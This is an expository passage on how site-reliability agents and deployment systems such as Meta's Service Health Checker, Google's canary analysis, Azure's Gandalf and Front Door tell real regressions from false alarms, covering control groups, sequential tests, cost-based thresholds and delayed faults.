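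A company that can choose who receives each change can separate the changes' effects more cleanly by assigning each one independently. Uber gives each new feature to one group of users and uses the rest as a control group, which lets it trace a rise in crashes to one feature among many. Suppose a company gives features A and B each to an independently chosen half of its users. About half of the people with A will also have B, and so will about half of the people without A. Any harm from B will then affect both groups about equally, so it won't distort the comparison for A, provided the features don't interact.

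### One live system, already failing

An agent in the middle of an outage usually has none of these arrangements. It is working on a single failing database, with no unchanged copy to compare it with. The agent also starts work when a metric is unusually bad, and such readings tend to improve somewhat even without intervention.

Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) put agents in roughly this position in *SRE-Marathon*. The experiment used three demonstration applications (two online shops and a train-ticket service), each with about sixty faults planted over an hour and around six active at any moment. A program removed each fault after four to twelve minutes, whatever the agent had done. The agent could read the alerts and act every two minutes.

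Depending on the application, between 39% and 76% of the alerts fitted more than one active fault, so when an alert cleared after a repair, the agent couldn't be sure which fault had gone or whether its repair was the reason. Several of the agents took about three minutes to notice a typical fault. If the faults' lifetimes were spread evenly between four and twelve minutes, an agent that took a useless action at three minutes and then waited five more would see the fault disappear half the time.

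In one run, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code tried two configuration changes that didn't work, then chose the correct repair, a rollback, at minute 52. The program removed the fault at minute 54, before the rollback had taken effect. A recovery at that point would have looked to the agent like its own success.

Tian and colleagues could tell an agent's repair from a fault's scheduled removal because they had the schedule of faults. They credited a repair only if the agent completed it before the scheduled removal and a check on that fault's own symptom became and stayed healthy. By this standard, none of the ten methods repaired more than 2.4% of faults on average. The best method still scored 41.3 out of 100 because the score also rewards grouping alerts and finding causes. They used two inexpensive models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, so the repair rates are a poor guide to what the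 best current models can do, although stronger models would face the same ambiguous alerts.

To measure the effect on users, Tian and colleagues repeated the same schedule without an agent. With Kimi K2.5, four methods produced between 24% and 50% more failed or slow requests than that run. But this comparison is also noisy. With the same model, an agent called ORBIT had 7% fewer failed or slow requests than the run without an agent, even though it never changed anything in the system. Another agent, OpsMem, took only five actions in three runs and had 24% more. One of those actions may have done great harm, or the runs may simply have differed. It's hard to tell which, because there was only one run without an agent to compare against.

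A real shop can't repeat its evening without the agent, but it can estimate what would have happened. *RANalyzer* uses data about the surrounding conditions, so it needs no control group. The shop could similarly use traffic to estimate how long pages should take to load. If they normally take 240 milliseconds at 2,000 requests a minute, the agent should compare its result with 240, not the 150 milliseconds measured an hour earlier. With this comparison, the agent would have kept the corrected footer. The estimate is less reliable during a serious outage, because the shop has few similar evenings to learn from.

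The agent can also watch a metric specific to the service it repaired. In another SRE-Marathon run, an agent rolled back a broken checkout service while four other faults were active. A check on that service recovered within five minutes and stayed healthy until the scheduled removal two minutes later. The overall failure rate would have been much weaker evidence, since any of the other faults could have affected it. The agent should also check when the recovery began, because a repair can't have started a recovery that was already underway.

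The agent can often create a control group by repairing only part of the system. The control group doesn't have to be healthy. If all twenty servers are failing 30% of their requests, the agent can restart five chosen at random and compare them with the other fifteen. It can try restarts, code rollbacks, memory limits and most configuration changes on a few servers first, but it can't do this when restarting the only database or changing its format. The effect of adding servers is harder to measure because the extra capacity also relieves the old servers, so both groups improve.

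Trying a repair on only some servers during an outage delays it on the rest. Suppose the repair would cut the failure rate from 30% to 10% if it works and raise it to 60% if it backfires. A five-minute trial on five of twenty servers leaves the other fifteen unrepaired. If the repair works, that means 750 more failed requests than repairing all twenty at once. If it backfires, the trial prevents 1,125 failures. Counting only these failures, the trial is worth running only when the chance of harm is above 40%. This holds only if an agent that repairs everything at once would still reach the right verdict after five minutes, which it may not do without a control group.

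## False alarms and missed regressions

Two groups of servers running identical code will give slightly different readings because they happen to serve different customers. A control group corrects for influences that both groups share, but not for this difference, which an agent can mistake for the effect of a change. How often an alarm is wrong depends partly on the quality of the check and partly on how many changes do harm.

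### Why most aborts can be mistaken

Suppose the bicycle shop makes 1,000 changes, and 30 of them (3%) do harm. Its check catches 90% of the harmful changes and raises a false alarm on 5% of the harmless ones. The agent aborts 27 harmful changes and about 49 harmless ones, so only about 36% of its aborts are justified. This share is the check's precision, and the share of harmful changes it catches, here 90%, is its recall.

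Better recall would hardly improve precision, which would rise only to 38% even if the check caught all 30 harmful changes. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise precision to 74%, because harmless changes are so much more common.

| Changes that do harm | False alarms on harmless changes | Aborts that are justified | Commits that do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | 36% | 0.3% |
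| 3% | 1% | 74% | 0.3% |
| 60% | 5% | 96% | 14% |

The 3% rate of harmful changes is realistic for routine releases. Li and colleagues report that Gandalf checked more than 1,200 regional releases of the services that manage Azure. It raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two harmful releases, so about 3% of the releases were harmful. With so few harmful releases, it reached 95% precision only because it raised false alarms on about 0.2% of the harmless ones. The paper gives the recall as 99.8%, but by its own counts Gandalf caught 37 of 39 harmful releases, or 95%. The 99.8% matches the share of approved releases that were harmless, which would have been about 97% even if Gandalf had approved every release.

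An agent's own work can go wrong far more often than a routine release. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents that carry out tasks by typing commands. They rebuilt the system as it stood when each agent first had a complete solution, ran the official grader on it, and compared the result with the agent's own check. When an agent's check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time.

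That precision is much higher than the shop's 36%, even though the agents' checks were worse. They caught only 61% of wrong solutions and passed 90% of correct ones. Their precision was high because roughly two thirds of the solutions were wrong. If only 3% of changes were harmful, about 16% of aborts based on the same checks would be justified. The high error rate also made a pass unreliable, since only 52% of the solutions that passed were correct.

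An agent repairing an outage probably falls between these cases. A restart that has worked a hundred times resembles a routine release, while a fourth guess at how to fix an unfamiliar fault is closer to the bottom row of the table. The agent should therefore take the same failed check more seriously in the second case.

### Many checks

A change usually has to pass several checks, and in Google's Canary Analysis Service a single failed check fails the release. If twenty independent checks each raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless changes, a harmless change has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of failing at least one. The chance is lower if the checks tend to fail together. STRATUS's severity score has a similar weakness, because one unrelated alert during a transaction can raise the score enough to abort a good repair.

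The shop could set each check to raise a false alarm on only 0.05% of harmless changes, which would keep the total at or below 1%. But each check would then need stronger evidence to fail, so it would miss more harm. Removing weak checks is often better. Davidovič and Beyer found that good health metrics, which stay stable while a system is healthy and change drastically when it isn't, are surprisingly rare. Google's teams got much better results from a few such metrics than from many loosely relevant ones, unless they had done a detailed analysis to justify the larger set.

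### Many readings

Checking one metric repeatedly has much the same effect. By chance alone, the shop has a minute with five or more failures about once every nineteen minutes, so an agent that aborts at the first such minute will abort about 80% of harmless changes during a half-hour observation window.

Retesting all the data so far after each new reading makes a false alarm more likely. An ordinary statistical test set at 5% has a 5% chance of a false alarm if an engineer runs it once, at a time chosen in advance. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022), Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian simulated 100 canary tests in which the two groups did not differ. They repeated the statistical tests after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. The Mann-Whitney test raised 57 false alarms, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised 64. Developers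 at Netflix had been rerunning canary tests in much the same way to catch faults early. According to *Always Valid Inference* (2015), by Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, the chance of a false alarm can reach 100% if the data keep coming.

A sequential test keeps the chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit however often somebody looks. Netflix's version draws a margin of error around each group's results. Suppose the shop measures what share of its pages load within 200 milliseconds. After *n* page loads, the measured share will differ from the true share by some chance amount. For one look at the data, the usual margin is

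ε = √( ln(2/α) / 2*n* )

where α is the permitted chance of error and ln is the natural logarithm. Netflix uses a wider margin, which holds for every *n* at once:

ε = 0.85 · √( (ln ln(e*n*) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)) / *n* )

With α at 5% and 1,000 page loads, the first margin is 4.3 percentage points and the second is 8.7. An agent using the wider margin can check the metric after every page load, but it needs about four times as much data to reach the same precision.

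Both margins apply to every loading time, not just 200 milliseconds. The test raises an alarm if the canary's and the control group's margins don't overlap at any one loading time, so it can catch a change that makes the slowest pages slower without altering the average. In the simulation with no real difference, it raised no false alarms. In live use at Netflix, it took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped videos from playing and 65 seconds to detect a slower start to playback. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the older method would have taken at least half an hour.

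If a change is harmless, a test that stops only on an alarm will usually run forever. Lindon and colleagues therefore added a second stopping rule, under which the change passes once the margins show that any difference is smaller than a tolerance the developer has chosen. Passing gives an agent a better reason to commit than the absence of an alarm, which may only mean that the agent has too little data.

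### Few requests

Real harm is hard to detect in a small sample. Suppose 0.1% of the shop's requests normally end in a payment error, and new code doubles this to 0.2%. In 1,000 requests, that means an average of two errors instead of one. An agent that aborts at two errors will catch the fault 59% of the time but raise a false alarm 26% of the time. If it waits for four errors, false alarms fall to 2%, but it catches the fault only 14% of the time.

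More data makes a good limit possible. In 20,000 requests, the shop would expect 20 errors from the old code and 40 from the new. Aborting at 32 errors catches the fault about 90% of the time, with a false alarm rate just under 1%. But a canary with 5% of the shop's traffic gets only 50 requests a minute, so collecting 20,000 takes almost seven hours. It takes about thirteen hours if the agent must also estimate the normal error rate from an equally small control group.

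Large faults are much easier to detect. Code that fails 20% of its requests would produce about ten failures on the canary in the first minute. A short check can therefore rule out a large fault but not a small one. For example, STRATUS approved its repair after 120 successful test requests, but a fault affecting 1% of requests would have had a 30% chance of going undetected in that test.

Checks that look at relative change are also unreliable when counts are very small. If the control group has one error and the canary has two, errors have doubled, though nothing may be wrong. Davidovič and Beyer acknowledge that their service's automatic tests behave extremely poorly when a metric is usually zero.

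### Meta's Service Health Checker

Meta has published an unusually full account of trying to reduce false alarms across a large company. Every code and configuration change has to pass its Service Health Checker before it reaches all of production. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* describes how the engineers who own a service define each check:

- A query names the metric, such as the share of requests that cause an exception, but leaves the machines blank. At each phase of a release, the deployment system fills in which machines received the change and which serve as the control group.
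- A threshold turns the readings into a pass or a failure. It can be fixed, such as an exception rate below 1%, or it can compare the changed machines with the control group. It can also tolerate a certain share of readings outside the limit, so that one odd minute doesn't stop a release.
- A phase rule sets when the check applies. Owners can skip the smallest canaries, where there are too few requests to support a conclusion.

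The threshold also includes a policy for missing data, which matters because a crashed server may report no errors. In Spinnaker's default judge, one optional setting replaces missing values with zeros, and the metric then passes even if every value was missing. Other settings mark the metric as having no data or make it fail. For an agent that has just restarted a server, failing the metric is usually safer.

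False alarms at Meta had several causes. Some thresholds were so tight that ordinary fluctuations crossed them, and some checks ran on too few machines. Others failed when an unreliable service outside their owners' control had trouble. Each false alarm paused or reversed a release and lengthened the queue behind it. Engineers stopped investigating the alarms, and some asked to delete their checks.

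To find bad checks, Meta's engineers built a daily process that labels past verdicts as right or wrong. It combines each verdict with what happened to the release afterwards, including whether an engineer dismissed the alarm and whether the team retried the same change after the rollback. These signals are useful but partly reflect what people believed, so the process can label a correct verdict as wrong if a team mistakenly dismisses the alarm and retries the change.

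Before changing a check, its owner can run the new version on 30 days of stored per-minute data to see how many past false alarms it would have avoided and how many known incidents it would still have caught. This test is probably better at measuring false alarms than missed incidents, because a service with 40 releases a month, 3% of them harmful, would have only about one harmful release to test against.

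Most owners never changed a new service's default checks, so improving the defaults did more overall than helping individual owners write better checks. Over one year, the company's false positive rate fell from 12.1% to 2.7%.

### What the 2.7% measures

The paper doesn't define its false positive rate, and the two likely meanings have very different implications. In statistics, the term usually means the share of harmless changes that set off an alarm. If that share was 2.7% at Meta, and if 3% of changes were harmful and 90% of those were caught, about half of all alarms would be false.

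The 2.7% is almost certainly the share of failure verdicts that were wrong, not the share of harmless changes that failed. Two senior engineers checked the rate by classifying 500 randomly chosen failures, and a sample of failures alone cannot measure the second share. They found that the reported rate was too low by 0.5%. On this reading, precision rose from about 88% to 97%, and with the same 3% and 90%, fewer than one harmless change in a thousand would set off an alarm. A sample of 500 is large enough to confirm the improvement, though chance alone could move its result by about 1.4 percentage points in either direction.

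Meta estimates precision and recall for each check, but its paper gives no overall figure for recall. The paper warns that a check loose enough never to fire catches nothing, but readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from better checks and how much, if any, came from looser ones. Two sets of checks could both have a false positive rate of 2.7% even if one caught 27 of 30 harmful changes and the other caught only 9. The paper credits the Service Health Checker with preventing a significant number of serious incidents each year, so it catches some harm, but the paper doesn't give the share.

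Recall is harder to measure because nobody has a list of the harmful changes that passed. Google's engineers considered letting some failed canaries through to see what happened, but decided the results would be too hard to interpret. Instead, they read reports on large outages to find those that canary analysis could have prevented. This method finds only the misses that became large outages. Li and colleagues' claim of 100% recall for updates to Azure's host machines has a similar limit, since it means that no bad update caused a high-impact outage.

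Other companies don't publish their rates of false alarms or missed regressions. SoundCloud's *Hands-Off Deployment with Canary* describes using slightly modified versions of the company's existing alert rules to decide when to roll back a release. The company says it is confident that the system detects any regression, but gives neither rate to support this.

### Thresholds that drift

A threshold that works today can become wrong as the service changes. If the shop adds large product photographs, pages may normally take 200 milliseconds to load instead of 150, and every release will exceed the old limit of 190. If the shop instead cuts the loading time to 80 milliseconds, a new fault can double it without reaching the limit. Google therefore advises engineers to review what counts as acceptable as a service evolves.

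Comparing each release with the one before removes the need for a fixed limit, but it can miss small declines that add up. If every release makes pages 2% slower and the check tolerates 2%, every release will pass, yet pages will take twice as long to load after 35 of them. The shop can catch this by also comparing each release with a version from several months ago.

Thresholds that adjust automatically can drift after only a few retries of a harmful release. Google's Canary Analysis Service ignores a test's failure if that test has passed too small a share of past releases. Suppose the minimum is 80%, and a test has passed 18 of the last 20 releases. An agent tries the same harmful release three times, and the test fails each time. The share falls to 18 out of 23, or 78%, so the service ignores the failure on the fourth attempt. (The real calculation gives more weight to recent and similar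 releases.) An agent that retries automatically should count repeated attempts at one change as a single observation.

### Choosing a threshold by the cost of each error

A precision of 36% isn't necessarily bad. If false alarms are cheap and misses are expensive, the agent should accept many false alarms. Let *p* be the probability that a change is harmful, given everything the agent has seen. Aborting is the better choice when

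*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If the agent misses the faulty checkout code for eight hours, 96,000 requests fail. If the shop's owners consider a day's delay to a harmless new feature as bad as 500 failed requests, the agent should abort whenever the chance of harm is above about 0.5%. With the check from the start of this section, the chance of harm is 36% after a fail and about 0.3% after a pass, so the agent should abort after a fail and continue after a pass.

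The limit is much higher for the outage repair that cuts the failure rate from 30% to 10% if it works and raises it to 60% if it backfires. Wrongly aborting it causes 200 extra failed requests a minute and wrongly keeping it causes 300, so if both errors last equally long, the agent should abort only when the chance of harm is above 40%. If the repair is well tested and backfires only 3% of the time, the same failed check again means a 36% chance of harm, so this time the agent should keep the change and continue monitoring it.

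The limit depends on how long each error lasts. If a mistaken commit would go unnoticed for hours but a mistaken abort would lose only ten minutes, the agent should abort much more readily. STRATUS's rule doesn't account for such differences, because it aborts after any rise in severity, however small and whatever the repair. Meta is extending its verdicts to show how far and how widely a metric crossed the limit, so the deployment system can respond in proportion.

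### What a false alarm does to an agent

Engineers sometimes overrule a correct alarm. In one case at Azure, Gandalf stopped an update to the service that provides computing power because faults had appeared in a different component. The team considered the faults irrelevant and asked to bypass the decision. Gandalf stopped the update again in the next group of regions, and the team then investigated and confirmed that the update had caused the faults.

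An agent with a fixed rule has the opposite problem. It acts on every false alarm, undoing a repair that worked and trying something else. If the first repair was its best guess, the next is probably worse.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, worked out when another attempt is worthwhile. Let *b* be the probability that the current solution is correct, α the chance that another attempt fixes an incorrect solution, and β the chance that it breaks a correct one. (This α has nothing to do with the one in the sequential test.) The expected gain from another attempt is

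(1 − *b*)·α − *b*·β

so the agent should stop once *b* reaches α/(α + β). If another attempt fixes 30% of incorrect solutions and breaks 10% of correct ones, it should stop when it is 75% confident. In the settings that Wu and colleagues measured, the limit ranged from 29% to 95%, so no single level of confidence suits every agent.

They also showed how much damage unnecessary repairs can do. In a stress test, a small language model solved school math problems and then revised its answers under deliberately unsuitable instructions. In 55% of 500 runs, a revision turned a correct answer into an incorrect one, and the checker accepted about a quarter of these harmful revisions. Forcing five rounds of revision reduced the share of correct final answers from 70% to 12%. With the stopping rule, the share was 72%, not clearly better than making no revisions. Because the test used an old, weak model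 and was designed to cause trouble, a current agent should break far fewer good solutions, but a false alarm still gives it a chance to break one.

The agent may also learn the wrong lesson from false alarms. If it records every aborted change as harmful, almost two thirds of those records will be wrong at a precision of 36%. It may then avoid the correct repair for the rest of the incident and, if it keeps its notes, in later incidents too.

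One remedy is to take a second reading and abort only if both are bad. If the errors in the two readings are independent, the share of justified aborts rises from 36% to about 91%, while the share of harmful changes caught falls from 90% to 81%. Harmful changes also stay in place longer while the agent waits for the second reading. The second reading helps much less if the source of the noise persists. If an unreliable payment provider set off the first alarm, it may well set off the second, and the agent will mistake this for confirmation and undo a good repair.

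## Regressions that appear after the check has passed

More data makes a health check more reliable, but only for detecting harm that has already begun. If new code starts to fail an hour after an agent has checked it, even a perfect comparison with a control group will miss the failure. How long the agent should wait, and whether waiting helps at all, depends on what is delaying the harm.

### Three kinds of delay

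Some harm builds up slowly. Suppose new code at the bicycle shop fails to release 100 kilobytes of memory after each request. Each server handles 50 requests a minute, so it loses 5 megabytes a minute, and a server with 1,800 megabytes to spare crashes after six hours. Queues can also build up. If the shop takes 40 orders a minute but new code sends only 38 confirmation emails a minute, a customer who orders after one hour waits about three minutes for the email, and a customer who orders after eight hours waits about 25 minutes.

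An agent can often catch this kind of harm early by measuring whatever is building up. After ten minutes the leak has used only 50 megabytes, too little to cause harm, but extending the readings in a straight line predicts a crash that evening. The agent still needs a control group that started at the same time. If it installed the code on all twenty servers at once, it has no control group, and the servers will all run out of memory at about the same time, with no healthy server left to take over.

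Other regressions appear only when the system does later work, such as a nightly clean-up or the replacement of an expired cache. For example, if new code can't read prices from an online shop's database, pages look right until the cached price list expires an hour later. The metrics don't worsen gradually beforehand, but the agent can usually find out when the work is due and either wait until then or run the job early.

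Microsoft Azure's *Azure status history* (2026) describes a case from 29 September 2026. At 09:38, Microsoft began updating an internal service in Sweden, which emptied the service's caches. The service's requests went to a shared backend instead, and by about ten o'clock the backend had roughly twenty times its normal traffic. Customers of the Azure OpenAI Service began to see errors at 10:03. A ten-minute check would have ended before the surge. At 11:21, engineers reviewed recent deployments of the Azure OpenAI Service, but the update responsible was to a different service. They linked the errors to that update at 16:30, half an hour after customers had stopped seeing errors.

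The third kind of harm comes from code that has not run yet. Suppose the shop's new code crashes on one request in 10,000. A canary with 50 requests a minute receives such a request about once every 200 minutes, while all twenty servers together receive one about every ten minutes. The amount of traffic a check covers therefore matters more than how long it lasts. Google Cloud (2026) reports a two-hour disruption of its Gemini models in February 2026, after a configuration change to a safety filter enabled code that failed on certain requests.

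Sometimes another change triggers the fault, and ordinary traffic may never reveal it. On 30 September 2026, a temporary pause on operating-system updates expired at Azure, and many network gateways restarted at once. They all requested their configuration from a shared service that an earlier change had made slower. The service had kept up until then, but it couldn't handle so many requests at once. Customers began to have problems at 20:30, engineers identified the earlier change at 23:55, and the outage ended when they finished rolling it back at 02:15. A canary could have shown that the earlier change made the service slower, but at normal load it wouldn't have shown an outage.

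### Azure Front Door, 29 October 2025

Azure Front Door is a Microsoft service that receives internet traffic for customers' websites at more than 200 edge sites worldwide. When a customer changes a setting, Front Door converts it into metadata that the servers at those sites can read. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) describes how a protection system then sends out the metadata in stages. At each stage, error rates and latency must stay within strict limits, and the system also rechecks the previous stage.

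Each server processed a new configuration in this order:

1. A master process loaded the configuration and passed it to the worker processes that serve customers.
2. The server reported that it was healthy, which allowed the rollout to continue.
3. The master process later freed the memory that held the old configuration.

On 29 October, a series of valid customer changes passed through two versions of Front Door's software and produced incompatible metadata. This exposed a bug in the third step, in the code that counts what is still using the memory. The master process crashed and brought down the rest of the server's traffic-handling software. The crash came about five minutes after the metadata arrived, but the protection system waited only about one minute between stages, so the servers were still healthy when they reported that they were.

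Microsoft's post-incident review, which Pingoru's *Rise Up incident* (2025) reproduces, gives the times in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:35 | Customer changes produce the incompatible metadata |
| 15:36 | The metadata reaches a pre-production stage, and health signals stay normal |
| 15:39 | Most edge sites have the metadata |
| 15:41 | Servers begin to crash, and customers begin to lose connections |
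| 15:43 | The protection system blocks all further configuration changes |
| 15:45 | Crashes have spread to edge sites worldwide |
| 15:48 | Monitoring alerts the engineers |
| 17:40 | Engineers begin sending out a corrected configuration |
| 18:30 | Some customers see improvement |
| 00:05 | Service is back to normal |

The protection system reacted two minutes after the first crashes, but by then the metadata had spread almost everywhere. Rechecking the previous stage didn't help either, because the metadata had passed through most of the stages before any server crashed. If Microsoft had held the metadata at the pre-production stage for seven or eight minutes, the crashes there would probably have stopped the rollout. Front Door normally delivered a change worldwide in five to ten minutes, so the extra wait would have roughly doubled the delivery time for every harmless change.

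### The corrupted "last known good"

After a successful rollout, Front Door saved the configuration as its "last known good", the copy it would use for an automatic rollback. Health signals were still good when the incompatible metadata had reached most sites, so the system saved that metadata in the copy, and restoring it would have brought back the fault. The engineers decided against going back to an older copy, for the sake of stability. Starting at 17:10, they removed the faulty settings from the latest copy by hand.

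The health check had approved both the change and the copy meant for undoing it, so a single miss defeated both protections. The corrupted copy explains only part of the eight-hour outage. Investigators didn't focus on configuration changes until 16:15, and recovery took more than six hours after the corrected version began to go out. Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Azure Front Door*, a sequel to the first account, attribute much of that time to a second defect. A crashed server should have recovered in about an hour by reusing a local store of translated settings. The defect discarded that store, so servers had to retranslate the settings of hundreds of thousands of customers, which took about 4.5 hours.

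A repair agent can save a bad state in the same way. Suppose STRATUS commits a change at 14:00 that will start to do harm at 14:35. At 14:30 it records the system's state and begins a second repair. When the severity rises at 14:35, it undoes the second repair and restores the state from 14:30, which includes the first change. The undo works as designed but leaves the fault in place, and each retry from that recorded state will start with the same fault.

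The agent can reduce this risk by keeping several older copies and by waiting much longer before it calls a state "known good" than before it commits a change. But an older copy lacks more of the valid changes that people have made since. Microsoft has taken both precautions to some extent. Its engineers can now return to any earlier "last known good" with a single click, and some critical Microsoft services run on a separate set of Front Door servers with a day-old configuration.

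Saved copies are still useful. During the gateway outage of September 2026, some gateways tried for about 30 minutes to fetch their configuration, then fell back on their own last known good copies and reconnected.

Microsoft's most useful repair to Front Door removed the delay. Servers now fully process a new configuration before the rollout continues, and Tiwari and colleagues expect this to expose any crash from incompatible metadata within ten seconds at every stage. Each server also has an isolated process called Food Taster, which loads every new configuration before the master process does. In a drill in January 2026, engineers gave it a faulty configuration. Food Taster crashed, the system halted the update within about five seconds, and customers noticed nothing. But Food Taster receives no customer traffic, so it can't reveal a fault that appears only when a customer makes a particular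 request.

Microsoft also added stages and lengthened the waits between them, which raised the delivery time for a change to about 45 minutes. By March 2026, with Food Taster running everywhere, Tiwari and colleagues had cut this to about 20 minutes and were aiming for 15 by the end of April. Recovery from a complete crash still took about an hour. Microsoft planned to bring that below ten minutes in April, and to isolate customers from one another's faulty settings by June.

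### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

No reasonable wait would have revealed the fault behind Google Cloud's outage in June 2025. Google's incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces, traces it to a feature that Google added on 29 May to Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google Cloud is authorised and within the customer's quota.

Google released the new code one region at a time. The faulty part would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made such a change during the release, so every region passed the check without running the faulty code.

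Two weeks later, on 12 June at about 10:45 Pacific time, a new policy with unintended blank fields entered Service Control's databases, which copied it worldwide within seconds. Service Control had no error handling for the blank fields, so it crashed, restarted and crashed again in every region. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes. The release had included an emergency switch for the feature, and they had used it everywhere within 40 minutes. In one large region, the restarting programs then overloaded a database, and full recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes.

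Google had released the code in stages, but the data that triggered the fault went everywhere at once. The company promised to spread such data gradually, leaving time to detect problems. It also promised to put every change to a critical program behind a feature flag, a setting that keeps new code off until engineers enable it for a few projects at a time. According to the report, a flag would have caught this fault in staging. That seems right only if a policy with blank fields had also reached staging, because with ordinary policies the engineers could have enabled the flag everywhere and seen nothing wrong.

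An agent watching the metrics on 12 June would have blamed the new policy, because the crashes began just after it arrived. Deleting the policy might have stopped the crashes, but the faulty code would have remained and could have crashed again on the next blank field. Li and colleagues acknowledge that Gandalf has the same limit and may identify the update that triggered a fault when the underlying cause is elsewhere.

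Before an agent commits a change, it can check whether the changed code has run. If no customer has used a gift voucher since the shop installed new voucher code, healthy metrics don't show whether that code works. A test purchase would help, but it would cover only the kind of voucher the agent tried.

### How long to wait

Suppose that the harm from a bad change begins after a random delay averaging 60 minutes, and that the delays follow an exponential distribution. This is the usual pattern when a trigger arrives at random but at a steady average rate, such as an unusual order that comes in about once an hour. The share of harmful changes that show themselves within *t* minutes is then

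1 − e^(−*t*/60)

The table also gives the chance that a change that has passed the check is harmful. It assumes that the check raises no false alarms and detects harm as soon as it begins. The last two columns use the rates of harmful changes from the earlier example, 3% for routine releases and 60% for an agent's less certain attempts.

| Observation window | Harmful changes caught | Harmful after passing, if 3% are harmful | Harmful after passing, if 60% are harmful |
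|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 15% | 2.6% | 56% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 1.1% | 36% |
| 3 hours | 95% | 0.2% | 7% |

For the less certain attempts, ten minutes without a visible problem provide almost no evidence that the change is safe. Waiting longer also brings diminishing returns, and the third hour reveals fewer than 9% of the harmful changes.

These figures apply only to random triggers. Front Door crashed after a nearly fixed delay of five minutes, so a four-minute window would have missed the crash every time and a window of seven or eight minutes would nearly always have caught it. Google's faulty code caused no harm until a change triggered it two weeks later, and that trigger did not depend on how much time had passed. An agent therefore gains more from finding out what could delay the harm than from adding an hour to every window.

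Waiting can also defeat the purpose of the check. The monitoring company Datadog built a detector for faulty deployments that took 60 minutes to give a confident result, which Datadog considered too late to be useful in many cases.

During an outage, more requests fail the longer a trial lasts. In the earlier example, trying a good repair on only five of the shop's twenty servers meant 150 extra failed requests a minute, which adds up to 1,500 in a ten-minute trial and 9,000 in a one-hour trial.

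The agent can avoid most of this loss by installing the repair everywhere after ten minutes and continuing to watch. If delayed harm then raises the failure rate from 10% to 60%, the shop loses an extra 500 requests a minute, or at most 2,500 if the agent notices and undoes the repair within five minutes. Extending the trial to an hour would lose 7,500 requests if the repair was good. But if undoing the repair takes hours, as it did at Front Door, installing early loses far more requests than the longer trial would.

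STRATUS can't easily work this way, because it decides once, at the end of a transaction, and its agent holds a lock until then. A three-hour window would block every other repair for that long. To avoid this, the agent would have to release the lock after the short check and treat its commit as provisional.

### How Gandalf looks back

Watching for longer brings back the problem of working out which rollout caused a fault. Azure has more than 300 rollouts a day, so a fault that appears after three days could have been caused by any of over 900. Gandalf deals with this by combining a fast check with a long look-back.

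The fast layer considers faults from one hour before to one hour after each update on each machine. It reads new data every five minutes and can decide in about five minutes. Li and colleagues chose the short period because most catastrophic problems at Azure appeared within an hour of an update, though they give no figures for this. The slow layer runs every hour on 30 days of data and takes about three hours to decide. If it finds harm, it can stop a rollout that the fast layer had approved.

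In one case, machines began to crash between 24 and 72 hours after an update to their networking software. The update script had skipped one version of the hardware, which left old firmware running with a new driver. Many other updates were in progress on the same groups of machines, but Gandalf identified the networking update as the cause while it was still in the canary stage.

Gandalf gives each recent update a score for each type of fault:

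score = Σ *wᵢ* · log((*Pᵢ* − *B* + 1) / (*B* + 1))

*Pᵢ* is the number of faults within 1 hour, 24 hours or 72 hours of the update, or in the whole time since it. The weights *wᵢ* for these periods are 8, 4, 2 and 1. *B* is the number of similar faults in the 72 hours before the update. A period counts only if *Pᵢ* is larger than *B*.

Suppose four machines develop a fault 48 hours after an update, and none had it before. The faults fall within the two longest periods, so the score is (2 + 1) · log 5. If the same four machines received another update half an hour before the faults, that update scores (8 + 4 + 2 + 1) · log 5, five times as much. Gandalf will attribute the faults to the newer update even if the older one caused them. It made this kind of mistake with the deleted folder. Comparing locations can correct the error, but only if enough of the faulty machines never received the newer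 update.

Preferring recent updates is still useful. Gandalf also lowers an update's score as time passes, and without this adjustment its precision fell by 58.8%. It kept attributing new faults to old updates that had caused the same symptoms, even though engineers had already fixed those bugs.

Gandalf's precision and recall of about 95% for Azure's management services don't show how well the long look-back works, because the paper doesn't separate early faults from late ones. Incomplete logs caused one of the two misses, and the other involved a component that reported only a general timeout. For host machines, missing a slow leak that never became a high-impact outage would not lower the claimed recall of 100%.

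Gandalf's methods suit updates that take hours or days to spread. Even its fast layer would probably have been too slow for Front Door, where the metadata reached most sites within four minutes.

### After the agent's session ends

An agent like AI Operator stops work on an incident when the alert clears. To look back at earlier changes as Gandalf does, it would first need a record that outlasts the session. Gandalf stores the time, place and version of each update. A repair agent should also save the earlier state and list what has not happened yet, such as the nightly clean-up or a voucher payment. The record should also include human engineers' changes, because otherwise the agent could attribute a regression only to its own.

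The later checks then need a trigger. If the shop's agent commits a repair at 4 p.m., a scheduler could start a new session at 5 p.m., when the price list expires, and another after the 2 a.m. clean-up. It could also start one when the first voucher order arrives or when an engineer changes data that the new code reads. The agent can instead cause some of these events early, as *Incident-Arena* does by requiring a repair to keep working after a restart.

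The scheduler and the record should run outside the system they cover. During the Google Cloud outage, some customers' monitoring ran on Google Cloud and failed with it, so they had no signal that anything was wrong.

The later session also needs permission to reverse a commit, and a practical way to do it. Gandalf can often prevent further harm by halting a rollout that is still spreading, but a repair agent may already have changed every server. By the next morning, engineers may have built other changes on top of the repair, and the shop will have taken orders overnight. If the agent can't remove its repair without damaging those changes or orders, it should hand the evidence to a person.

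## Symptoms that disappear while the fault remains

The fourth premise is that harm shows in the metrics once it begins. A later check can catch harm that takes time to develop only if this premise is true. It is false for a masked fault, which is still present but doesn't show in the metrics the agent is reading.

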